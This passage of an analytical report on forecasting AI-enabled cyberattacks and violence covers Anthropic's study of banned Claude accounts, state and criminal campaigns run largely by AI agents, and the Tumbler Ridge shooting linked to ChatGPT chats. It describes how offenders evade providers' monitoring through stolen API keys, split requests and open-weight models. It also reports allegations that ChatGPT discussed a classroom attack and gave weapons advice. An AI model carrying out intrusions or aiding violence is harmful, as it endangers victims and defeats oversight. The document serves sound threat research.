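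In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a way to break into software through a flaw its maker doesn't know about. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented this. If so, this attempt would be missing from any count based on damage.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The sample is therefore not random and does not cover all the hackers who misused Claude. It leaves out everyone Anthropic never caught, and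 probably anyone it banned after a single vague request.

The researchers scored each account from 0 to 100 on how worrying its use of AI was. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to more people using Claude for work inside networks they had already entered, but they accept that better detection may have contributed.

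Better detection alone could raise the riskier offenders' share of the accounts Anthropic catches. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of these offenders were active in each half of the year, and that Anthropic caught 67 low-risk offenders each time. If it caught 33 of the riskier offenders in the first half and 85 in the second, their share would rise from 33 to 56 percent, although no more of them were active. But for detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier offenders and no better at catching the others, so detection probably explains only part of it.

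Technical skill correlated only weakly with risk (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in risk. The researchers removed skill from the risk score before calculating this figure so that they would not be comparing skill with itself. The number of techniques an account used had a similarly weak correlation (0.27).

The best marker of a high score was using Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Of the 832 accounts, 54 did this, and they scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring method partly explains the difference, because it gives this kind of activity the most weight.

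Skilled hackers may still be more dangerous than unskilled ones, despite the score's weak correlation with skill. The score reflects how much AI contributed, and experts may need less help. Experts may also be better at avoiding a ban, in which case the skilled people in the dataset are the careless ones.

Guru and colleagues also write that the riskiest actors were "not always the loudest or the most prolific", meaning that the kind and number of techniques these accounts used often looked ordinary. The study has no data on boasting, so the quote is not evidence that dangerous offenders avoid publicity.

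### Why the risk score is not a forecast

The score is the sum of the offender's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Forecasters' equations for expected harm multiply their factors, so the result is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that the score would still identify accounts that deserve attention when one component is absent or unclear. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally gets a coding agent to produce a self-spreading attack program. The user has no malicious intent, so multiplication would give a risk of zero, but Anthropic would still want to know that its model had written the program.

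The score adds its components together, which makes it unsuitable for estimating harm. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 1, and one account scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 while another scores 0.6 on all three. Both add up to 1.8, but multiplying the components gives 0 for the first and 0.216 for the second. The score therefore ranks the two accounts equally, although a forecaster would treat them very differently. An account that scores 60 is not expected to do twice the harm of one that scores 30, and adding up the scores of many accounts doesn't give their total harm. Guru and colleagues also say that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The rise from 33 to 56 percent therefore measures a change in how worrying the banned accounts were, and the damage they did could have risen by more or less.

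### GTG-1002 and its critics

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and has linked to the Chinese state received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that the group had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group used 30 of the catalogued techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to how it connected those techniques, which let the agent go from one stage of an attack to the next largely by itself.

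According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), independent researchers disputed the announcement because it included no technical indicators, which are traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers that other defenders can look for in their own records. Outsiders therefore had to take Anthropic's word for what happened. This is a good reason to be cautious about the details, but it doesn't show that the account was wrong. The group relied on openly available hacking tools, so it may have left few distinctive traces to publish. Anthropic did include indicators for several cases in its September 2026 report, which makes those easier to check.

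A later case makes the GTG-1002 account more believable. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person used Claude and an OpenAI model to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Researchers recovered records from the attacker's servers showing that the AI ran 5,317 commands in response to 1,088 instructions, or about five per instruction. This evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's word, and it shows that Claude could do this kind of work a few months after GTG-1002, though not that it did so for GTG-1002.

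Check Point Research adds that all the operations in its digest were exposed by the attackers' own mistakes or a provider's monitoring, and none by the victims' defences. Mandiant found that victims' own staff discovered about half of the intrusions it investigated. Both findings can be true, because a victim can discover a break-in without being able to tell that AI carried it out.

### Spies, extortionists and a lone hacktivist

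Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so forecasters can learn little from them about typical misuse, but they can compare what different offenders hid from the public with what those offenders did on Claude.

| Offender | Targets | What the offender made public |
|---|---|---|
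| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly governments and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Nothing that Anthropic mentions |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Companies in several industries, including technology providers and an airline | Stolen data, to make a victim pay |
| French-speaking hacktivist working alone | 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations | A searchable database of people linked to a political movement |

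Anthropic found the Russian group's behaviour consistent with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. The group used AI at every stage of its work, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. It also had AI agents check whether security products had detected its tools and rebuild the detected ones. The decision rule would predict this effort to avoid detection, because the group valued access far more than public credit, which was worth almost nothing to it.

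The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used AI for much the same work but needed some of it to become public. After stealing more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, they posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. One affiliate ran a shop for stolen payment cards from a web address that imitated the French national police, which Anthropic believes was branding. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting security flaws, while also extorting them.

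The hacktivist hid their use of Claude but publicized the stolen data. For a month, they ran the campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so the activity appeared to come from the customers who owned the keys. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. Some of the records included people's political opinions. The hacktivist put the results on anonymous websites where visitors could search by name for people linked to the movement. Publishing the data was the purpose of the attack, but exposing the stolen keys would have ended the hacktivist's access to Claude. A forecaster who saw only the websites would have recorded an attack by an unknown person and had no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

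### Whether intent now separates offenders

Anthropic concludes from such cases that the main difference between criminal groups and state-sponsored ones "is no longer sophistication but intent". All three offenders in the table attacked many victims, built their own tools and processed more stolen data than one person could have handled by hand. Anthropic believes each campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If this is right, the technical quality of an attack is no longer strong evidence of who is behind it.

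Other evidence supports the part of the claim about attribution. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that analysts see hackers increasingly building new software for each attack. This makes it harder for investigators to recognise groups by the tools they reuse, as they did in the past.

The broader claim rests on selected evidence. Anthropic looked for striking cases, so it would have left out hacktivists who achieved little with AI. The hacktivist in its report exploited a previously undocumented weakness in website software and may already have been an able programmer. The weak correlation between skill and risk among banned accounts doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns how much AI helped, not what the offender could do in total.

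Governments also have some advantages that better models don't remove. They can pay staff for years, keep access without making money from it, and protect their hackers from arrest. The Russian group reached some of its targets by breaking into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then singling out guests connected with Ukraine. Such an operation takes patience and knowledge of what the government wants. AI has probably narrowed the gap between governments and other attackers much more in technical labour than in the ability to sustain an operation, which has a lot to do with how long an intrusion stays hidden.

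Intent is hard to judge even from inside the provider's system. Anthropic describes an espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. They collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence and examined foreign governments' networks, but concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims in China. They may have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it like the contractors at I-Soon, or building experience for a career. Each motive would suggest a different forecast of what they do next.

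Even so, a provider often has better evidence of intent than an outside investigator, because it can read what the offender asked for. But it should treat stated purposes with some suspicion, since someone who wants help with a crime has good reason to disguise the request.

### What providers miss

The largest gap in providers' knowledge is the use of open-weight models, which developers can't see. The gap mattered less when these models were much weaker than the best commercial ones. Srsly Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* says they are now "extremely useful" for offensive work. It cites an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, which found that the model competed well with leading American models on structured security tasks, though not at finding and exploiting new flaws. Stronger versions have since been released.

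Johnson reports that an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November 2026 that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and that many groups did well enough with older open-weight models. If misuse is absent from the newest commercial models, it may therefore be because offenders are satisfied with what they already have. Anthropic found no hacking operations on its strongest models, which have extra safeguards. Those safeguards may be working, but Anthropic can only report the operations it detects.

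Stolen accounts cause a different kind of error. The provider can see the activity, but it appears to come from the rightful customer, so a forecaster might attribute a thief's misuse to the company whose account was stolen. Some stolen access also passes through several sellers before anyone uses it. A Russian and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. Any criminals among those customers may have sincerely said they used Claude when they hadn't, so forum posts about which models offenders prefer could be wrong even when nobody is boasting.

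Offenders also divide their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more offenders seemed to be using several models. In one case, an influence operation, probably from Russia, that OpenAI had caught before used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reported that such activity was seldom limited to one platform.

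When offenders use more than one AI service, each company sees only part of the misuse, and adding the companies' reports together counts some people twice. Suppose 100 offenders all use the same two services, and each company independently catches 30 percent of them. On average, 9 people would appear in both reports, so the 60 accounts listed would belong to 51 people, and the other 49 offenders would appear in neither report.

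When a provider bans an account, it loses track of the person who used it. The offender may give up, open another account or move to a model that nobody monitors, and the provider's figures would often look the same in all three cases. A fall in detected misuse after a wave of bans is therefore weak evidence that misuse has fallen.

### What victims reported to the British authorities

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) hears from organisations under attack, so it can learn of AI misuse that no provider sees. On 24 November 2026, its officials said they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software designed to test network defences with cheap open-weight models or with model access from illegal resellers. Providers' records of misuse are weakest for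 these two routes.

The officials found no new kinds of weakness exploited in these attacks and thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Anthropic similarly observed that the attacks in its own report used familiar methods. The officials thought the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The NCSC also called the activity noisy, meaning that the tools probe so much so quickly that defenders can easily notice them. It warned that future tools might put more emphasis on stealth. Victims mostly report what they notice, so the NCSC is most likely to hear about noisy attacks. A spy who used the same models slowly and selectively would be much less likely to appear in its figures. Espionage intrusions also usually go undetected for long enough that some from September would still be hidden in November.

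Part of the rise could also come from greater attention to AI. An organisation that had read about these tools in the news might report an attack as AI-assisted when it would earlier have blamed ordinary scanning. But the incidents included outages and break-ins, and the NCSC's staff examined them, so relabelling is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

### Why forums and providers give different pictures

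Hughes and colleagues found little disruption from AI on criminal forums, while Anthropic describes individuals doing the work of whole teams. The accounts differ partly because most of the forum data are older, and otherwise mostly because the two sources cover different people.

Suppose 10,000 people on forums try to use AI for crime and 100 of them succeed in doing something serious. A researcher who reads a random sample of posts will mostly see the 9,900 who were disappointed and correctly conclude that AI has changed little for the typical member. A provider that investigates the most alarming accounts will mostly see the 100 and conclude, also correctly, that AI can turn one person into a serious threat. To estimate total harm, a forecaster needs both the proportion who succeed, for which the forum study is better evidence, and the damage each success does, for which the provider's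 report is better.

The successful 100 would also be less likely to post about their methods. For example, the hacktivist using stolen keys might have lost them by posting.

Company data and criminal marketplace posts can also be used to correct each other. A seller on criminal marketplaces advertised a chatbot called Xanthorox as its own privately hosted AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google could recognise its own service, which forum readers could only have suspected was involved.

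Providers also have commercial reasons to publish some cases and withhold others. Reports of caught criminals show customers and governments that a company is vigilant, and reports of impressive attacks also advertise how capable its model is. But a company may not want to publish cases in which its safeguards failed badly. So it's hard to say whether provider reports as a whole overstate or understate misuse. They are most useful as evidence that a type of misuse has happened at least once.

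### Chatbots as confidants

In *Bombing Alone*, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe who were convicted or died in their attacks. In about 64 percent of the cases, the offender had told family or friends of the plan. Many of these relatives and friends also knew about the grievance or ideology behind it.

The figure is the share of known attackers who talked. It doesn't show how many people who talk this way go on to attack, because the sample leaves out everyone who made such remarks and did nothing. The sample may also include too many talkers, because someone who confides in a friend is easier to catch and convict before an attack.

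Such a person can also confide in a chatbot. The decision rule doesn't explain this kind of disclosure well, because a chatbot offers no public recognition or gain in credibility. People may simply want to talk, or want help with a plan, and may not think of the company as listening. A private remark could be better evidence of intent than a public threat, since the speaker isn't trying to frighten anyone. It could also be fiction, anger or a dark joke, and the company doesn't know the speaker as a friend would.

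In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violating its rules on violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it. OpenAI later wrote to the Canadian government that it hadn't referred the account to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Eight people died, five of them pupils at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026).

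The ban ended OpenAI's view of one account, but the attacker kept using ChatGPT through another. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that OpenAI found the second account only after police had released the attacker's name. A friend who stopped listening would at least have known that the attacker was still around and still angry.

Later reports make more serious allegations about the conversations. In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were exchanges in which ChatGPT discussed an attack on a classroom. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes a report of violent fantasies and advice on weapons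 accessories in the months before the shooting. If the allegations are accurate, the shooter got advice from ChatGPT as well as confiding in it. Any of the conversations that took place after June 2025 happened on an account that OpenAI had not connected with the person it had banned.

After the attack was linked to the banned account, OpenAI told Canadian officials that it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible several months earlier, according to Global News (2026). It also promised further changes. Under the new policy, it would report a credible threat even if the user didn't name a target or a time. The Logic quoted the company as saying it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

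That is easier to say once the outcome is known. As an invented example, suppose a company flags 100,000 accounts for violent content and 10 of the owners will go on to attack someone. Under a strict standard, it refers 500 accounts to the police, including 3 of the 10. Under a looser one, it refers 10,000, including 8. The looser standard gives the police a chance to stop five more attacks, but they have to look into 9,500 more people, or 1,900 for each additional attacker. Even under the strict standard, more than 99 percent of the people referred would never have attacked anyone. Whether the looser standard is worth it depends on what the police do with a referral, since a brief conversation harms an innocent person much less than a raid. In *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit reported that experts it spoke to urged caution for similar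 reasons.

A referral policy also changes the record that forecasters use, because a lower threshold would produce more referrals even if no more people were planning violence. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, expected OpenAI to review old cases under the new standard, but the company did not specifically confirm that it would. If it does, police could receive reports in one year of threats made over several years, much as Bulgaria discovered five years of spying at once.

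As more people learn that a chatbot's provider may call the police, they could disclose less, because they would face a larger Δq for each confession. Careful planners would say less or use a model that nobody monitors, while impulsive people and those in distress would probably continue to talk. Impulsive and distressed people would then make up a growing share of the disclosures providers see, and providers could come to believe that people who plan violence are less careful than they are.

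## Putting motives and detectability into threat models

A threat model explicitly describes who might cause harm, by what route, how often and how severely. A model built from provider reports, leak sites and police files is affected by the gaps in each source. Cyberattacks are the best example of how researchers handle these gaps because, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), AI-enabled hacking is among the most developed areas of AI risk modelling.

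### Actors in a quantitative model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) models nine kinds of attack, describing each by its actor, target and method. Motive isn't a separate feature, because the researchers think it follows from the actor and the method. The actors come from a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC) that Nevo and colleagues published in 2024.

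| Level | Typical actor | Attacks in the model |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Phishing that redirects invoice payments |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords; stealing and selling access to networks |
| OC3 | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Flooding a company's servers with traffic; ransomware against smaller companies; ransomware against large ones |
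| OC4 | A leading hacking institution | Sabotage of a regional power company; sabotage of a major one |
| OC5 | A top-priority unit of a leading state | Stealing designs from an aerospace and weapons company |

None of the nine models includes recognition as the attacker's aim. They would therefore treat a hacktivist group and an equally skilled extortion crew alike, as would the attacker tiers in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, although the hacktivists might choose a target for its publicity value.

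The choice of scenarios also depends on the public record. The researchers favoured attacks that were common in historical data, so types of attack that usually stay hidden were less likely to be chosen. They still included espionage, but only one kind.

### From ten groups to $102 million

The expected harm from each attack is the product of the four factors introduced at the start: actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and harm per success. The researchers first estimated a baseline without useful AI. For ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees, it was

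10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The estimate of ten groups rests on a series of assumptions. The researchers started with 700 affiliates, based largely on how many LockBit had at its peak, and assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups. They then estimated that 40 percent of these groups attacked companies of this size, that 40 percent of those both locked and stole data, and that 29 percent of the groups that did both broke in through software flaws. The 6.4 percent chance of success comes from multiplying the success rates of nine steps, which range from 50 percent for running malicious code on the victim's computers to 90 percent for collecting the data.

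To estimate how AI changes these numbers, the researchers used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts imagined an AI model that could solve a task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and estimated each factor for attackers who had that model. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. With ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert considered 50 combinations.

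Making the estimates was so much work that the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then drew many random samples from the estimates, using one expert's answers at a time, to produce a range for the total harm.

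With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. The estimate fell for ransomware against large companies and for OC5 espionage, where all four factors went down. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead highly skilled spies or get in their way. Part of the fall comes from the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very high values.

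The simulated experts also seem to have underestimated the increase in risk. In the one scenario that both panels covered, their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human panel's on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human panel expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. No human panel estimated the uplift for espionage.

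The AI in the study is also out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by themselves (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). The finding that AI lowers the risk from elite spies should now carry almost no weight.

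### What the model does about unseen incidents

The researchers acknowledge that attackers publish little and mostly reveal their successes, and that victims can report only attacks they have noticed. They deal with this by giving wide ranges and having an expert review each model, but they don't correct any count for the probability of detection. A wider range doesn't move the central estimate, which stays too low if the data leave out most incidents.

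Some figures in the ransomware example come from counts of groups that listed victims, and the researchers presumed that attacks which groups "claimed" had succeeded. Invented victims would make such figures too high, and unlisted ones would make them too low. In the Netherlands, unlisted victims had a far larger effect.

Two of the researchers' other methods avoid the problem because they don't depend on what offenders announce. One estimates how many attacks a group has time for. At about five person-days per attempt, six full-time attackers could in theory make six attempts a week. The researchers halved this to allow for delays, which gives about 150 a year. They also estimated 350 from known successes per person and a 10 percent success rate, and 400 from how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200. With the model's own success rate of 6.4 percent, the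 estimate of 350 would have been about 550, so the final figure depends a lot on the working-time estimate.

The other check uses ransom payments. If every ransomware affiliate earned as much as the modelled groups, victims would pay about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put payments in 2024 at $813 million, which is reasonably close and includes payments from victims who never appeared on a leak site. Spies collect no ransom, so forecasters can use only the working-time method for them, and outsiders seldom know how many people a spy agency employs.

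### Why some offenders adopt AI and others don't

In the nine models, attackers are assumed to have full access to the AI and to use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers too often treat an AI's ability to do harm as the risk itself. Risk also depends on how often offenders use that ability and how much damage they do with it. Swanda later worked on the nine models.

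Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four things that make offenders likely to adopt an AI tool. Lower costs attract people who want money. The ability to attack many victims at once appeals to them too, and to political groups and governments. Tools that need little expertise attract opportunists. Offenders are also more likely to adopt a tool if it gets past defences at least as well as their current methods, which probably matters most to spies, because they lose their access if they are discovered.

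A cheaper tool saves an offender little unless it replaces a large share of their costs. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 estimate that AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could do. But if writing emails makes up 5 percent of a fraudster's costs, doing it for a thirtieth of the price saves less than 5 percent overall.

Phishing may be an example. Chatbots could write fluent emails from late 2022, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual increase until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. The supply of addresses seems to have limited phishing more than the ability to write emails did. Cormac Herley's explanation of scam emails also suggests that writing ability was not the main limit, since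 scammers may write unconvincing emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply.

These figures are better evidence of how much phishing occurs than of how much of it uses AI. If fraudsters had replaced human writers with chatbots and sent the same number of emails, the totals would not have changed.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also used 100 prompts to ask GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for technical help that a hacker might want. The models complied at least 90 percent of the time and gave correct answers 33 to 55 percent of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate, because the help mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill. Their reasoning has held up better than their verdict, since today's models can carry out whole attacks.

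Motives can also discourage offenders from using AI. Programmers on criminal forums may avoid it because their peers look down on it, and a spy may avoid a commercial model because the provider could be watching. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn that developers will see less of the threat if attackers move to open-weight models. The offenders who value secrecy most have the strongest reason to move, so a provider's detection probability is probably lowest for them. Estimating total misuse by dividing all of a provider's cases by a single detection probability would then undercount spies and overcount careless criminals.

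### Actors in OpenAI's safety frameworks

AI developers also publish frameworks that define when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mostly describes actors by skill. A model reaches "High" for biology if it can help a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole process when connected to laboratory equipment. The accompanying risk descriptions mention terrorism by non-state actors and, for hacking, catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors". Apart from the reference to terrorism, the thresholds don't depend on why someone would do harm or whether they would want credit for it.

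OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, has a similar scale. Its middle tier for hacking covers models that give small organisations a substantial advantage, for instance by carrying out "long-running stealthy" campaigns or avoiding discovery. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* also counts meaningful help with stealthy intrusions as a sign of "High" capability. OpenAI treats stealth as something a model can provide but doesn't consider which offenders would want it.

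Leaving motive out of a threshold makes sense because the *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and a single actor with any motive could be enough to cause it. OpenAI also points out that some safeguards may have to address harms that have never happened, for which there are no incidents to count. But a forecaster can't learn from a threshold how many people will try to cause harm.

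Detectability affects whether the safeguards work. OpenAI can monitor users and stop malicious ones before they do too much harm. This should work better against careless offenders than against patient ones who split up their requests or use stolen accounts. OpenAI can also give access only to people it trusts, which requires judging their motives.

The framework may soon change. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the "Critical" level. Astra has since reached that level, and in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Thresholds like these have mostly developed separately from quantitative models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that a companion paper to the nine models called such fragmentation the central obstacle to progress.

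### Correcting for false and missing records

Three simple corrections can make up for some of what these models leave out. The counts, shares of true claims and detection probabilities in the examples are invented.

Say that one year's public record contains 40 attacks claimed by status-seeking offenders and 6 attributed to covert state actors. If 60 percent of the claims are true and a true attack of this kind has an 80 percent chance of entering the record, the number of attacks is

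40 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 30

For the covert state actors, assume that all six attributions are correct. The result then depends almost entirely on the detection probability:

| Detection probability | Covert incidents implied by 6 records |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 300 |

The record contains nearly seven public claims for every covert incident. After correcting for detectability, covert incidents could be two-thirds as common as status-seekers' attacks, twice as common, or ten times as common.

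The estimate for status-seeking offenders is much less sensitive to the assumptions. If 40 to 80 percent of claims were true and the detection probability were between 0.7 and 0.9, the number of attacks would be between 18 and 46, whereas the estimates of covert incidents in the table vary fifteenfold. Chance adds to the uncertainty about covert incidents, because only six were detected. Even if the forecaster knew that the detection probability was exactly 0.1, the 95 percent confidence interval for the number of covert incidents would run from about 22 to 131.

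The probability of 0.8 applies to successful attacks. Groups rarely announce their failures, so failed attempts are much less likely to enter the record. A forecaster estimating the number of attempts can't use 0.8 for all of them.

### When the record is empty

Dividing by the detection probability doesn't help when nobody has recorded a single case, because zero divided by anything is zero. But an empty record still limits how many incidents there could have been. Let N be the average number of incidents to expect in a year and p the chance that any one of them enters the record. If incidents happen and come to light independently of one another, the chance of an empty record is e^(−Np). The 95 percent upper bound is the value of N at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

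e^(−Np) = 0.05

Np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

N ≈ 3 ÷ p

If each incident has a 0.8 probability of being detected, a year without a recorded case means that the average was probably below 4 incidents a year. At a probability of 0.1 the bound is 30, and at 0.02 it is 150. The bound of 150 means only that the empty record can't rule out an average that high, not that 150 incidents took place.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that researchers have written thousands of papers about altering images and files to fool AI systems, including malware detectors, but that there is a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using the mathematical methods in those papers. This is fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare where they cause visible damage. It is weaker evidence that they are rare against malware detectors, because an attack that fools a detector sets off no alarm.

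Several years without a recorded act lower the upper bound. If each act had a 0.1 probability of detection, ten years without a record would limit the average to 3 acts a year, provided that neither the rate nor the probability changed. AI may change both, so a decade without records from before today's models is weak evidence about the next few years.

The bound is also too low if investigators discover incidents in groups. If a spy agency breaks into ten organisations in each campaign and investigators find either all ten intrusions or none, the formula applies to campaigns rather than individual intrusions. The upper bound at a detection probability of 0.1 is then 30 campaigns, or 300 intrusions.

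### Correcting for late discovery

The record for a recent year is also incomplete because defenders haven't yet found some intrusions that they will find eventually. To estimate the share found so far, suppose that intrusions begin at a steady rate over a period of T days. Suppose also that defenders are equally likely to discover an intrusion on any day it remains hidden, so that the delays follow an exponential distribution. If λ is the daily rate of discovery, the chance that defenders have found an intrusion that began u days ago is

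1 − e^(−λu)

Some intrusions began yesterday and others T days ago, with every age in between equally likely. Averaging over all the ages gives

share found = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λu)) du = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

The rate λ is ln 2 divided by the median delay, or 1 divided by the mean delay. For a median delay of 122 days, λ is 0.693 ÷ 122 = 0.00568 per day. Over a 365-day year, λT is 2.07, and the share found is 1 − 0.874 ÷ 2.07, or 58 percent.

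The table uses Mandiant's median dwell time for all intrusions, its median for espionage and its mean for BRICKSTORM. The last column applies the formula to 90 days, as a forecaster might for attacks using a newly released AI model.

| Delay before discovery | Share found by the end of the year | Share found 90 days after a model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 14 days | 94% | 78% |
| Median of 122 days | 58% | 22% |
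| Mean of 393 days | 35% | 11% |

To correct a count, the forecaster divides it by the share found. The correction can be combined with the one for detection probability, as long as that probability is the chance that an intrusion *ever* comes to light. If six covert intrusions are on record at the end of the year, the detection probability is 0.1 and the median delay is 122 days, the estimate rises from 60 to

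6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.58) ≈ 103

The shares in the table are optimistic, partly because they cover only intrusions that somebody eventually finds. If defenders never find half of the spying intrusions, they have found only 29 percent of the total by the end of the year, not 58.

The measured delays are also too short, partly because victims have deleted the logs that would show when an intruder got in. A short observation period biases them further. If the true mean delay is 393 days and a researcher counts only intrusions that began and were discovered in the same year, the measured mean is about 104 days, because intrusions that take longer to discover are left out. Mandiant avoids most of this second bias by counting the intrusions it investigates in a year, whenever they began. But if the number of new intrusions is rising, recent ones with short delays will still be overrepresented.

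AI makes a steady rate of new intrusions unlikely. If the rate doubles over the year, more of the intrusions are recent, and with a median detection delay of 122 days, the share found by the end of the year falls from 58 percent to 53 percent. Victims may also take months to publish what they find, or never publish it.

The 35 percent figure could also be too low, because a few very long cases may have pulled up BRICKSTORM's mean delay. Most of its victims would then find the intruders sooner than the formula assumes.

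### The case for weighting visible offenders

Visible offenders are less common than they appear in the record, because one persona can make hundreds of threats. Even when the record contains seven claims for every covert incident, claimed attacks can be a minority of all attacks after the corrections. Visible offenders still deserve weight because they are the ones most organisations will encounter. A hospital deciding how many security staff to hire should care a great deal about common attacks, even if most of them do little damage.

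Visible attacks can also be measured, which lets forecasters find out when they are wrong. Someone who predicts next quarter's ransomware attacks can check the prediction within months, while a prediction about spying may take years to check. Forecasters can use visible attacks to test general assumptions, such as how quickly offenders adopt a new model, before applying them to covert actors. They will need to adjust the results, because spies have different reasons for adopting AI. Being easy to measure doesn't make an attack important, however, and relying on available data may be why the human experts in the nine-model study examined ransomware and not espionage.

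Visible offenders can also give an early sign that a capability has spread. If an unskilled person boasts of an attack and the boast proves true, more skilled people can presumably do the same. But the person boasting may not have been the first to do it. Anthropic reported a state-linked group using AI agents for espionage in November 2025, about ten months before Britain's NCSC began to see a marked rise in noisy AI-assisted attacks. In that case, a covert actor had the capability before visible attacks showed that it had become cheap and widely available. This is only one case, and the public knows about it because a provider happened to be watching. Forecasters should therefore use true boasts to judge how far a capability has spread, not when it first appeared.

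### The case for weighting covert actors

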